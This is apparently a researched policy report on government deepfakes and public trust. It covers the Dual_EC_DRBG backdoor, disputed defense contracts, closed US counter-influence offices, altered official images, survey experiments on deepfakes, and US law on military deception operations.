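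In 2006, NIST adopted a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which uses two published points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. A computer can easily multiply such a point by a whole number, but it can't practically work backward from the result to find the number. The generator holds a secret number *s*. It releases most of the digits that identify the point *s*Q and uses *s*P to calculate its next secret number.

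Now suppose that whoever chose the points arranged for P to equal *d*Q and kept the number *d* private. That person can take the released point *s*Q and multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

The result reveals the generator's next secret number, and therefore every number after it. The missing digits leave about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can easily try. Anyone who doesn't know *d* sees two ordinary points and has no practical way to find it, or even to tell whether someone else knows it.

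#### What the NSA did and how NIST responded

The cr.yp.to blog (2014), by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, recounts that two public studies in early 2006 showed the output of the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG was not random enough, and that NIST adopted it anyway. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever picked its constants could easily have built in a back door. Most cryptographers assumed nobody would use the generator after that, but dozens of commercial software libraries included it.

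In September 2013, The New York Times reported that the NSA had put a back door in the standard, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. According to the documents, the agency had written the standard and pushed for its international adoption. In Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency’s cryptography ‘back door’, say scientists*, Richard George, who worked at the NSA as a cryptographer for 41 years, denied that there was a back door and insisted that the agency had generated P and Q randomly, but he was repeating what others had told him. The evidence for the back door is strong, but it is not proof, because nobody has published the number *d*.

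NIST reacted within days. It reopened the standard for public comment and "strongly" advised against using the generator, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013). In November it began reviewing how it made cryptographic standards, and it later removed the generator from the standard.

Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* reported that outside experts on that review blamed too much trust in the NSA and too little cryptographic expertise at NIST. In his slides *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* (Kelsey, 2014), NIST's John Kelsey wrote that the NSA had provided the generator and that NIST had had many reasons to reject or modify it. Physics World quotes an admission that NIST had asked whether the algorithm had a back door when it should have asked whether it could have one.

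The experts advised NIST to hire more technical staff and involve more outside researchers. According to Kelsey's (2015) summary of their report, they thought NIST could still consult the NSA, but only if it could assess the advice and reject it. NIST (2015) described changes to its procedures and released a revised version for a second round of public comment.

#### Whether later proposals met more resistance

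At least one protective program lost trust. In 2017, Reuters reported that experts from several US allies, including Germany, Japan and Israel, were opposing two NSA encryption methods, Simon and Speck, at the International Organization for Standardization. Some suspected that the agency was promoting the methods because it knew how to break them. The NSA withdrew the weaker versions, and the responsible group dropped the rest in 2018. However, another group at the same organization adopted both methods for radio tags.

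Nobody had published a back door in either method, so the resistance was partly due to the NSA's reputation, which would have drawn opposition even to honest proposals. Delegates also complained that the NSA had explained too little about its design choices.

NIST seems to have recovered better. According to Kostyuk and Landau (2022), its relationship with cryptographic researchers had gone from tension to trust before the scandal. Researchers from many countries still took part in its later open competition for encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and NIST published the first resulting standards in 2024. No survey measured how far trust in NIST fell in the meantime.

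The case weakens the argument that NIST can test deepfake detectors independently because it is outside the Defense Department. NIST was outside the department in 2006 too, but that didn't help because it relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked. An independent detection agency that had to borrow specialists from an influence command would have the same weakness.

Detectors are also harder to check than Dual_EC_DRBG was. Shumow and Ferguson could show how a back door would work because the whole design was public and only a few equations long. A deliberate blind spot in a detector's trained weights would look much like an ordinary weakness. But a bad detector is easier to replace than an international standard, since anyone can run a suspicious video through a competitor's product.

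### A defensive contract mistaken for propaganda

A program can also be suspected of deception it had no part in. On February 5, 2025, the commentator Ian Miles Cheong asked on X why the Defense Department had given Reuters $9,147,532 for "active social engineering defense" and "large scale social deception". His post had more than 7.8 million views, according to the Daily Dot (2025). A week later, Elon Musk, who was then advising President Trump on cutting government spending, made a similar insinuation without explaining what the contract was for, and Trump repeated the claim. Dale and Bertrand checked it for CNN in *Musk, Trump deceive about a Trump-era Pentagon contract for ‘social deception’ defense* and found it misleading.

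The contract papers don't support the accusation. The contractor was Thomson Reuters Special Services, a data company with the same parent as the Reuters news agency. HigherGov's *Definitive Contract FA865018C7886* shows that the company won the contract in open competition in September 2018, during Trump's first term. It was worth up to $9.1 million and ran until November 2022. The contract came from DARPA's *Active Social Engineering Defense*, a call for research on protecting people from attackers who trick them into doing something harmful or giving away sensitive information. A common example is a fake bank email that asks for a password.

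The company's project within that program was called "Large scale social deception." According to Raw Story, the Defense Department said the company's job was to test how well defensive tools worked. Testing a defense against deception requires examples of deception, which challenge teams supplied for DARPA's deepfake program. The alarming name may therefore refer to simulated attacks, though the contract record includes no explanation.

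The Federalist (2025) interpreted the program less innocently, as having developed bots capable of psychological warfare. This interpretation has some merit, because DARPA wanted software that could step in between a user and a suspected attacker and draw out the attacker's identity, which takes some deception. Software that can fool a scammer might also fool a voter. But that capability doesn't show that the software was used that way, and the critics' own evidence concerns a defense program. The papers contain nothing about the news agency or messages to the public.

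The mistake was easier to make because, by 2025, the military was publicly known to have run fake accounts and asked for deepfakes. A contract with "social deception" in its title therefore looked like another such effort. Reuters was a poor target for this suspicion, because its reporters had exposed the military's anti-vaccine campaign eight months earlier.

This case is weak evidence of lost trust, because people who viewed the accusation did not necessarily believe it, and nobody measured what they thought afterward. The contract had also ended more than two years earlier, so the accusation could not have led to its cancellation. For deepfake defense, the case mostly suggests that a program's name and documents can be misread, since a detection program's invoices will mention fakes. If an agency published a plain description of each contract when it signed it, it could at least point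 to that description when someone found the title.

### The closure of offices against foreign influence

The United States lost much of its civilian defense against foreign influence between late 2024 and 2026. The reasons officials gave suggest a cause other than the government's double role as detector and producer of deepfakes. If that role were the cause, this would be the largest loss on record from it.

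| Office | What happened | Main reason that officials or supporters gave |
|---|---|---|
| Global Engagement Center, State Department | Lapsed in December 2024 when Congress didn't renew its mandate | Censorship |
| Foreign Influence Task Force, FBI | Disbanded by order of February 5, 2025 | Other priorities, "weaponization" |
| The Global Engagement Center's successor, State Department | Closed in April 2025 | Censorship and waste |
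| Election specialists, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Fired or transferred in 2025 | Departure from the agency's mission |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center, national intelligence office | Cut back and dispersed from August 2025 | Redundancy and censorship |

Attorney General Pam Bondi ended the FBI task force in a few lines of a Department of Justice memo, *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025). She wanted to free resources and "end risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion". She also limited criminal charges against unregistered foreign agents to conduct similar to traditional espionage.

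In April, the State Department put the successor office's remaining staff of about 40 on paid leave, after already firing about 80 contractors, according to ASIS International (2025). Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the office of censorship and wasting money, as KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation* reported. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025), Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called the original center an assault on free speech.

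The Department of Homeland Security complained of "electioneering" at CISA, according to ProPublica. The White House made a similar charge in its budget proposals. For fiscal 2026, it proposed cutting $491 million from CISA's $3 billion budget, and budget director Russell Vought described the agency's work on false information as a hub of censorship, a charge Cybersecurity Dive called debunked. The fiscal 2027 proposal repeated the charge, AFCEA reported.

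#### The dispute over the intelligence center

The Foreign Malign Influence Center is the most relevant of these offices because it had told the public about specific fakes. Before the 2024 election, it helped debunk a Russian video that appeared to show someone destroying mail-in ballots in Pennsylvania.

In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, folded the Foreign Malign Influence Center's work into other units. Her office, ODNI, called the center redundant in a fact sheet and accused it and its predecessors of helping to suppress free speech. Its main example was that a predecessor had discussed the *New York Post*'s story about Hunter Biden's laptop with Twitter in October 2020, shortly before Twitter removed it. ODNI didn't claim that officials had asked for the removal, and wrote only that the relationship "may have been used" against Americans. It also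 objected to the 2017 intelligence assessment that Russia had tried to help Trump win, calling it manufactured.

Critics dispute almost all of this. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* argues that the center never recommended censoring anyone and that it also exposed Iranian attempts to undermine Trump's campaign. By law the center can't formally close until 2028, but Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council said that Gabbard was ending it "in all but name", according to Arab News' *Trump slashing intelligence office workforce and cutting budget by over $700 million*. He also denied that it was redundant. The center's duties are now scattered among several offices, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

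ODNI put the saving at $7 million or more a year, out of more than $700 million for the whole reorganization, so cost alone is a poor explanation for singling out the center.

#### Censorship disputes or military deception

Anger at military deception probably did not cost these offices their support. Bondi, Rubio, Gabbard, Vought and Mast gave reasons for the closures that concerned censorship, politics and money, and did not mention the deception. The military units that ran it, which such anger should also have hurt, kept working, and the government kept funding sham news sites in the same months that it closed the civilian offices.

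The partisan explanation fits this pattern much better than the government's double role as detector and producer of deepfakes does. The evidence is limited because one administration made nearly all the decisions, so they aren't independent cases. Official reasons can also be pretexts. But if the hidden motive had been disgust at military deception, the administration probably would not have preserved that deception.

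The closures also show how much support the offices had among politicians rather than how much the public trusted them. An office can lose its budget even when most people still believe its warnings or have never heard of it.

This case resembles Pakistan in that critics accused these offices of using protection against foreign deception as a cover, here for controlling what Americans could say. The CIA really had used a vaccination drive as cover, whereas the accusation against these offices remains heavily disputed, but it was enough to end the programs. A deepfake detection office would be open to the same accusation whenever it called an American's video fake, even if it were separate from the military or the country had no influence units at all.

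#### What remained for the 2026 elections

The cuts affected local election officials. In September 2025, CISA told California it would no longer take part in a task force supporting county election offices, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025). Landers (2026) reported in August that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce in Trump's second term.

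The military's share of the work shrank too. The Election Security Group, run by the NSA and US Cyber Command, turns intelligence about foreign threats into warnings and operations. According to the Miami Herald commentary *For the first time in a decade* (2026), the group was inactive less than six months before the midterms. The NSA told CNN that it had named an official to lead its election work as part of a wider intelligence effort. The censorship explanation fits this case less well, since the group mainly dealt with foreign hackers and propagandists.

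The double role probably didn't cause the closures, but the closures may have made its harm worse by leaving more of the defense to the Pentagon. In a 2026 commentary on the State Department's efforts to counter foreign propaganda, Lawfare regretted that Rubio had shut the office that could have coordinated them, and noted that the Pentagon's record in psychological operations was not a good example to follow.

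### Altered images from official accounts

In 2026, Americans learned without a leak that their government posted misleading AI images. On January 22, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had helped lead a protest at a church in Saint Paul, Minnesota. Levy Armstrong looked calm. About half an hour later, the White House's X account posted the same picture, altered to show her face contorted and tears running down it.

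*White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported that the White House didn't disclose the change. Vice President JD Vance reposted the altered version. When reporters asked about it, the press office referred them to a post in which spokesman Kaelan Dorr wrote that "the memes will continue". Calling the picture a meme implies that viewers would recognize a joke. But David Rand, a Cornell University professor, said in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026) that the purpose of this realistic image was much more ambiguous than that of the administration's earlier cartoons.

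By the count in Genetic Literacy Project's *AI-generated images are becoming a tool of government disinformation* (2026), it was the account's fourteenth AI-generated post of Trump's second term. Others followed from officials' own accounts:

- In July, Trump posted a doctored photograph of Barack and Michelle Obama, according to CTV News' *Trump posts doctored photo of Barack and Michelle Obama*.
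- In October, he posted before-and-after pictures of a White House column. Google's detection tool flagged one as made or edited with OpenAI's software, and the number of steps beside the column didn't match, according to gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026).
- In November, a post about a brain injury suffered by the son of Markwayne Mullin, Noem's successor, mixed real and AI-generated details, according to Lead Stories' *Real AND AI-Generated Details In Trump Post About Markwayne Mullin's Son Jim* (2026).

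Some official posts were plainly meant as jokes. ABC News' *Trump administration's social media posts ahead of elections criticized for being inflammatory* (2026) reported that, days before the midterms, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins posted a picture of a man apparently accused of food-aid fraud inside fake Halloween costume packaging. Critics called it inflammatory, but few viewers would have thought the packaging was real. The arrest photograph is different because it misrepresented the behavior of a real person whom the same government was prosecuting. Her lawyer told CBS News that the image could prejudice the jury pool (*White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*).

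The arrest picture also became an accidental test of a detector. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) describes how reporters ran it through Google's SynthID, which looks for hidden marks that Google's AI tools leave in images. The tool first indicated that Google's AI had altered the picture. Later tests, done at Google's request, gave inconsistent results, and one classed the picture as authentic. Google couldn't explain the discrepancy.

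The inconsistency hardly mattered, because Noem's original was public and anyone could compare the two pictures. If the original had stayed on an agent's phone, a White House spokesman could have cited the test that classified the picture as authentic, and outsiders would have had little evidence to dispute it.

The Intercept, CBS News and Huamani relied on that comparison, Google's tool and outside experts, and none cites a verdict from a federal agency. The lack of a federal verdict is weak evidence about even-handedness, because the offices most likely to issue public warnings dealt with foreign fakes and had mostly closed. Still, the government warned voters about a Russian ballot video in 2024 but left journalists to correct its own picture in 2026.

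Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that such posts make it harder for the public to trust anything the White House shares. Michael Spikes of Northwestern University made a similar point to Huamani. Both were making informed predictions and had not measured the effect. The picture may not have reduced trust much, because many of the president's supporters may have enjoyed it without believing it, and many of his opponents may already have had little trust in the White House.

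If Farid and Spikes are right, the damage comes from a different source than the one critics of military deepfakes worry about. The White House acted openly toward its own citizens, so neither secrecy nor a ban on military propaganda at home would have prevented the damage. An American who now doubts a federal warning about a fake may be thinking of the weeping protester, a censorship dispute or a covert campaign in Manila, and a falling trust score alone would not show which.

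## What surveys and experiments show about trust

A fall in trust can have several causes, which an experiment can separate by randomly assigning what participants see. Most published experiments on deepfakes measure trust in the news or support for politicians. Few examine trust in a government's judgment of what is fake, so applying the results to government detectors takes some guesswork.

### Whether deepfakes lower trust in the news

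An early experiment, published in 2020, tested 2,005 British adults with a 2018 BuzzFeed video. In it, a synthetic Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. Then the comedian Jordan Peele appears beside him and reveals that he is supplying the voice. One group saw the whole video, and two others saw clips that ended before the reveal. The researchers then asked everyone whether Obama had ever used that insult about Trump.

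| Version | Thought he had | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 4-second clip | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26-second clip | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video with the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

The clips deceived no more people than the full video did, but left more people unsure. The researchers concluded that this uncertainty reduced trust in news on social media. If so, the reduction was tiny. People who saw a clip were 8.5 percentage points more likely to be unsure, and unsure people scored 0.175 points lower on a trust question with four possible answers. Multiplying the two gives a fall of 0.015 points. The researchers randomly assigned which video people saw, but not whether they were unsure, so something else about unsure people could explain their lower trust. Every participant saw some version of the deepfake, so there was no comparison with people who had seen none.

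*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people took one of two picture quizzes. In one, participants had to identify which pictures AI had made, and they got only 28% of the answers right. In the other, participants had to identify where pictures had been taken, and they got 88% right.

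Campante and colleagues report that the AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered trust in news by 0.1. Trust in the newspaper itself fell by about 0.02 points from 2.9, on a scale with a maximum of 3. Yet people who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more often than the other group over the next three days. After five months, the share still subscribed was about 1 percentage point higher, which meant about a third fewer cancellations.

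Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers compare sources. Suppose a careful newspaper has an error level of 2 and a careless site has 4. AI fakes add 3 to the site's level but only 1.5 to the newspaper's, because the newspaper checks its pictures. The newspaper is now less reliable than before, at 3.5, but the site is at 7, so the gap between them has grown from 2 to 3.5. Readers can therefore use the newspaper more even though they trust it less.

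As fakes multiply, a government detection service could benefit in the same way, but only if people believe that it removes errors and don't suspect it of adding some by covering for its own side's fakes.

### Whether crying "fake" protects politicians

Researchers measured the liar's dividend in five American experiments with 15,287 participants between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had made an offensive remark. Some then read a statement, invented by the researchers, in which the politician dismissed the story as fake. One version stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

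When participants had read about the scandal, these two versions raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations on average. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. When participants had watched the scandal on video, claiming that the video was a deepfake did not raise support in three of four tests. In the other test, in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

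That is good evidence that people trusted video more than text at the time, but a poor guide to late 2026, because generators have improved so much that "someone faked this video" is now a far more believable excuse. Even during the experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of software that makes fake videos fell from 22% in early 2021 to 8% in late 2022.

The liar's dividend may also come less from AI than from the advantage politicians have long gained by denying things. Claims of fakery did 0.10 standard deviations better than an apology but only 0.06 better than a plain denial, and the latter difference could be due to chance.

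It is less clear whether these statements changed what people believed. In the last experiment, the share who thought the politician had really made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%, but earlier experiments, which used vaguer questions, gave mixed results. Claims of fakery didn't reduce trust in the media compared with silence, but only 23% to 33% of participants trusted the media to begin with, which left little room for a drop.

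Only one experiment included a fact-check, which appeared to cancel the liar's dividend. But the dividend in that experiment was only 0.08 standard deviations, and the researchers tested only one fact-check, so the result can't show whether a correction from a distrusted agency would work.

None of the experiments tested the situation most relevant to a government that makes deepfakes. A foreign ministry could dismiss a genuine video of its soldiers as an American fake and cite SOCOM's published request for deepfake technology. Citing the request ought to make the denial more believable, but how much more is unknown.

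### Real and suspected fakes in Sudan

Audiences can also decide for themselves that something is fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) examines how this happened in Sudan, where people have little trust in the media. A war began there in April 2023 between the army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by General Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti.

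In March 2024, the news presenter Jonny Gould posted a recording on X in which Burhan appeared to order an attack on civilians. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organization, found that AI had generated it. Mohamed classified 106 of the most-liked comments on the post. About 82% expressed distrust of the post and 9% expressed trust.

Only 10% of the reasons Mohamed identified in the distrusting comments concerned AI or fabrication, so the distrust does not show strong resistance to deepfakes. The largest group, 37%, concerned Gould's reputation or motives. In another 16%, commenters accepted the recording as real and objected only to the story he told about it. One argued that the army was right to use the buildings before its enemies bombed them. Mohamed concludes that many people rejected the fake because it clashed with their politics, so a fake that suited their politics might well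 have fooled them.

In the reverse case, from July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a genuine leaked recording of him was AI-made. Of 105 comments, 91% rejected his excuse and 2% accepted it. Many commenters thought that AI couldn't yet produce overlapping voices, local slang and inside jokes. That argument was sensible in 2023, but it weakens as generators improve.

Fewer people believed Ardol's excuse than believed the fake Burhan recording, but these were only two posts, by different people about different events. Comments also differ from survey answers, because people who comment are probably more political than people who only read, and choosing the most-liked comments favors views the crowd already approved of.

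The rumor of Hemedti's death is more worrying for anyone who builds detectors. Early in the war, supporters of the army claimed that he was dead and that new footage of him was AI-made. Deepfake detection contradicted the claim, but many people still believed it. In a Beam Reports survey, 378 respondents had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing that he was dead. Of these, 53% believed the video was real, and 47% distrusted it or weren't sure. Mohamed thinks that many people wanted the rumor to be true, either as a punishment for Hemedti or because his death might end the war.

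Sudanese official channels have also spread synthetic media. A member of the public used AI to make a recording of Hemedti and said so, but national television later promoted it as authentic. The ruling Sovereign Council's accounts shared an AI-generated video of the Jebel Marra region. Many Sudanese accuse independent fact-checkers of bias too. A more accurate detector would therefore not have helped much, because a large part of the audience would not have accepted anyone's verdict.

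### Whose labels people believe

A warning label helps some viewers more than others. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) examines how well people who had seen deepfakes could recall what was real. Recall was worse among people who had a better opinion of President Biden, found the fake statements believable, or spent more hours on the news. It was better among people who used a greater variety of news sources. These are correlations, and the experiment didn't vary who issued the label.

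*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) came closer to comparing sources. Its 1,000 online participants, divided into four groups, rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw only the headlines. The second also saw political bias ratings from Ground News, a news-rating company, and the third saw the same ratings reversed. The fourth saw ChatGPT's judgment of each headline, from "accurate" to "inaccurate".

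The paper's title overstates its results. Ground News's ratings raised perceived accuracy slightly more than ChatGPT's judgments did, although ChatGPT's judgments made people more willing to share a headline. On average, the type of assessment mattered little. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests it explained about 0.1% of the variation in accuracy ratings.

ChatGPT's advantage was that it persuaded people about equally well across the political spectrum, while Ground News persuaded conservatives much less than liberals and moderates. Even this comparison has a flaw, because Ground News provided information about political slant and ChatGPT provided information about accuracy. Participants may have been responding to the type of information rather than its source.

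A fair test would show people the same video with the same verdict and change only the named source, such as a federal agency, a social network or a university laboratory. Hoq and colleagues didn't include a government or a platform, so their experiment can't rank the three. If official labels resemble Ground News's, they would probably also divide people by party, and the censorship disputes over the closed federal offices would make this worse. Even without a scandal, people could stop using a government detector if they got used to asking a chatbot.

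### Whether citizens mind covert operations

Americans have often told pollsters that they dislike covert action. In a 2012 poll on how to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, more people chose open military action than covert action. But Myrick points out in *Why So Secretive?* that such polls don't show whether people object to the secrecy itself. They may object because they expect covert operations to fail or to involve ugly methods.

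In three survey experiments published in 2020, Myrick described the same conflict with the same outcome to Americans and varied whether the government had hidden its involvement. Participants only weakly preferred openness and cared far more about whether the operation worked. They were willing to support a successful covert operation even after it became public. This held when the operation used force, when most Americans had opposed intervening, and when secrecy brought no practical advantage, although secrecy bothered people more in that last case.

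In other American experiments, participants were more willing to support interference in a foreign election for humanitarian reasons than to protect US leadership or economic interests.

These findings give little reason to expect public anger to restrain covert deception. They offer only limited reassurance to people who run influence operations, because participants forgave deception when it succeeded, and the exposed US operations have had little success. Nobody has shown that the fake accounts in the Middle East and Central Asia persuaded anyone, and the military could hardly present discouraging vaccination in the Philippines as a humanitarian success.

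Approval is also different from trust. A voter can be glad that the government deceived Iran and still wonder whether its next video is real. Myrick measured approval, while Byman and colleagues were writing about trust when they warned that discovery would damage a democracy's credibility, so both could be right.

Propaganda aimed at a government's own citizens seems to divide them more. *Does Hard Propaganda (Also) Work in Democracies?* reports a June 2020 survey in which Americans judged pairs of images that the Trump administration had used during the Black Lives Matter protests. Compared with ordinary political messages, the images made the government look stronger to Trump's supporters and opponents alike, but they also hardened his opponents' opposition. The administration had used the images openly, so the survey is more relevant to the White House's altered arrest photograph than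 to a hidden campaign abroad.

### An experiment on the double role

There doesn't appear to be a published experiment that tells people their government makes deepfakes and then measures their trust in its detector, though one may exist. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run in the United States, where the necessary facts are already public.

All participants would watch a video and see a federal detector's verdict on it. Beforehand, they would read one of three short, true texts:

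- The control text would explain how the detector works.
- The "own government" text would add that SOCOM had asked companies for deepfake technology, and that people linked to the US military had run fake accounts with AI-made faces.
- The "foreign government" text would add comparable facts about Russia instead.

The text about Russia is necessary because reading about deepfakes can worry people regardless of who makes them, as the German quiz did. The effect of the government's double role is the difference between the group that read about the United States and the group that read about Russia. The texts should also include only claims that the record supports. Telling participants that the military had impersonated foreign leaders would probably produce a larger effect, but it would measure their reaction to an unproven claim.

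The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. If trust is *p*₁ in one group and *p*₂ in another, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of finding a real one. Detecting a fall in trust from 50% to 45% requires 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group and 4,680 for all three. That fall is about 0.1 standard deviations, the same as in the German experiment, so it is a reasonable target. Detecting a fall of only 2 points would require about 9,800 people per group.

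A fall in trust might mean that people now distrust all detectors, not just the government's. To check this, the researchers could tell half of the participants that the same verdicts came from a university laboratory. Comparing the fall in trust between the two halves would take more participants, about 3,100 in each of four groups if the falls differ by 5 points.

Some of the detector's verdicts should be wrong, because losing trust in a verdict is harmful only if the verdict is correct. When it is wrong, losing trust is an improvement, which a study with a single question about trust would mistakenly record as damage. The videos should also include a fake that favors the United States and that the detector correctly identifies. People who doubt that the agency is impartial might believe that verdict more readily than any other, because the agency has no obvious motive to invent it. If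 they did, publishing such verdicts would be an easy way for a real agency to earn trust.

### Lasting trust and foreign audiences

Even well-designed online experiments mostly measure what people think a few minutes after reading something. When Campante and colleagues surveyed a different and much smaller sample in February 2026, nearly a year after the quiz, they found no effect on concern about misinformation or on trust. The increase in visits had also faded within weeks. But the effect on subscriptions was still growing after five months, so effects on behavior don't necessarily fade when effects on attitudes do.

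Survey experiments could also greatly underestimate the lasting harm of a real scandal, because participants read a single paragraph that no one repeats or argues about. In Pakistan, militants kept citing the CIA's vaccination ruse long after the news broke, and researchers could measure the damage in children's vaccination records.

The experiment could also overestimate the harm, because every participant reads the paragraph, while most Americans have probably never heard of SOCOM's requests. If one person in ten learns of them, and trust falls by 5 points among those people, the average fall across the country is half a point.

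The largest gap in this research is foreign audiences. The experiments on trust and the liar's dividend described here took place in Britain, Germany and the United States, but the US operations that have been exposed targeted people in countries such as Iraq, Iran and the Philippines. Researchers can study the audiences that foreign propaganda targets. In *Foreign Anti-Mainstream Propaganda and Democratic Publics*, Mader, Marinov and Schoen (2022) ran eight survey experiments on Kremlin messages with 2,303 German voters, partly to test whether telling people who sent the messages makes a difference. Researchers could run a similar study in the Philippines, reminding some participants of the US campaign against Chinese vaccines and then asking all of them whether they believe an American warning about a Chinese deepfake.

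Such a study would still miss many of the people who are most important to include. In Sudan, real and imagined deepfakes spread through private WhatsApp groups and by word of mouth, reaching even people who are rarely online and would never join a survey panel.

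## Laws and review procedures for government deception

No US law appears to forbid the military from deceiving foreigners with a deepfake. The law does limit whom an operation may target, and it specifies who must approve the operation and what Congress must be told. Officials also need a way to decide whether a particular fake is worth the risk. The government has a formal procedure for making a similar decision about secret software flaws, but apparently none for deepfakes.

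### Limits on influencing Americans

The clearest limit is Section 398 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which protects Americans by barring the Defense Department from spending money on any clandestine influence operation "designed to influence" US politics, US policies, Americans' opinions, or media that US organizations produce for a US audience. Congress added the section in December 2022, three months after the Pentagon ordered a review of its online influence work.

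The rule applies only to operations "designed" to influence Americans, which leaves a large gap. If a command forges a video for viewers in Manila and a million Americans see it the next day, the command has not broken the rule unless it intended to influence them. The rule also doesn't require the department to correct the video. It covers only clandestine operations funded by the Defense Department, so it arguably doesn't apply to a site like Al-Fassel, which discloses its US funding on an "About" page. It also doesn't apply to the altered arrest photograph that the White House posted openly.

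Section 398 also requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees in Congress within 48 hours after the military carries out a new influence plan or changes the scope of an existing one. The notice must describe the audience, methods, cost and desired outcome, and a yearly report must list every plan. Congress therefore learns of an operation after it starts, when a fake may already be circulating. The notices cover plans rather than single messages, so a unit that adds a deepfake to an approved campaign may not have to report it unless the addition counts as a change of scope.

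A similar rule, section 395, requires notice of sensitive military cyber operations. Ali argues in *The Bloody Nose* (2019) that the rule won't change the oversight of some operations, particularly those used to prepare for a conventional attack.

### Covert action and clandestine military activity

Before the CIA carries out a covert action, the president must approve it in a written "finding" and report it to the intelligence committees. The covert-action law exempts traditional military activities. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* (Section 394) counts clandestine military activity in cyberspace as a traditional military activity. It also confirms that such activity can include information operations where no fighting is going on.

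The same fake can therefore need different approval depending on who releases it. The CIA would need a presidential finding, while a military command could act on the defense secretary's authority. In a Modern War Institute article, Tramazzo concludes that section 394 "likely" exempts deepfakes that support military campaigns. Some cases remain doubtful, such as an agent handing a foreign official a video on a memory stick, which may not count as acting in cyberspace.

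The CIA's approval process may also be less strict than it sounds. A former senior White House lawyer told Byman and colleagues that once the president has approved a covert action, the CIA alone would decide whether to use deepfakes in it.

### Congress's deepfake provisions

Congress legislated on deepfakes in the defense act for fiscal 2020, but its concern was foreign fakes. As Tramazzo recounts, the act ordered intelligence agencies to study how foreigners use deepfakes as weapons and set up a competition to develop detection technology. The agencies must also tell Congress when they have credible information that a foreign entity is aiming deepfakes at American elections or domestic politics.

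The act's definition covers media made with machine learning that falsely depicts events, a person's words or conduct, or people who don't exist, no matter who makes it. The invented internet users that Joint Special Operations Command asked for in 2024 would fit this definition, but the act's duties to study and report foreign deepfakes wouldn't apply to them.

### Deception in war

The laws of war allow a good deal of deception, but Byman and colleagues distinguish lawful ruses from perfidy, which is unlawful. A combatant commits perfidy by persuading an enemy that the law of war requires one side to protect the other, and then betraying that trust. Their example is a fake email that invites enemy troops to meet a Red Cross representative and leads them into an ambush. Using a deepfake of the representative for the same purpose would also be perfidy.

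Lawful ruses include decoys, false intelligence meant for the enemy to intercept, and bogus orders that seem to come from enemy commanders. The forged video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms resembles a bogus order, so if Russia made it, the deception itself may have been lawful. However, armies must take constant care to spare civilians, and that video reached the general public. Tramazzo adds that customary law forbids degrading treatment of the dead, which could rule out some fakes of dead militants.

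### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The US Code's amendment notes list no change to section 394 after 2018. The defense act for fiscal 2026 did give the head of Cyber Command new duties for planning military cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

The Department of War order that brought back the term "psychological operations" also required the Pentagon's policy office to revise its 2016 instruction on these operations. The whole change was due by the end of September 2026. The order concerns the name and sets no new limits on deception.

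Bigger changes are under discussion. One amendment in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 ISO En Bloc 1*, a package from June 2026, would replace "military information support operations" with "psychological and cognitive warfare" in the law that lists special operations activities. Another would require the defense secretary to decide whether information is a domain of warfare, like land or sea. A third would order a study of letting colonels and Navy captains approve tactical information operations, a power that now belongs to four-star commanders. According to its text, the current approval process causes bottlenecks, but such operations carry legal and diplomatic risks that may justify keeping approval at senior levels.

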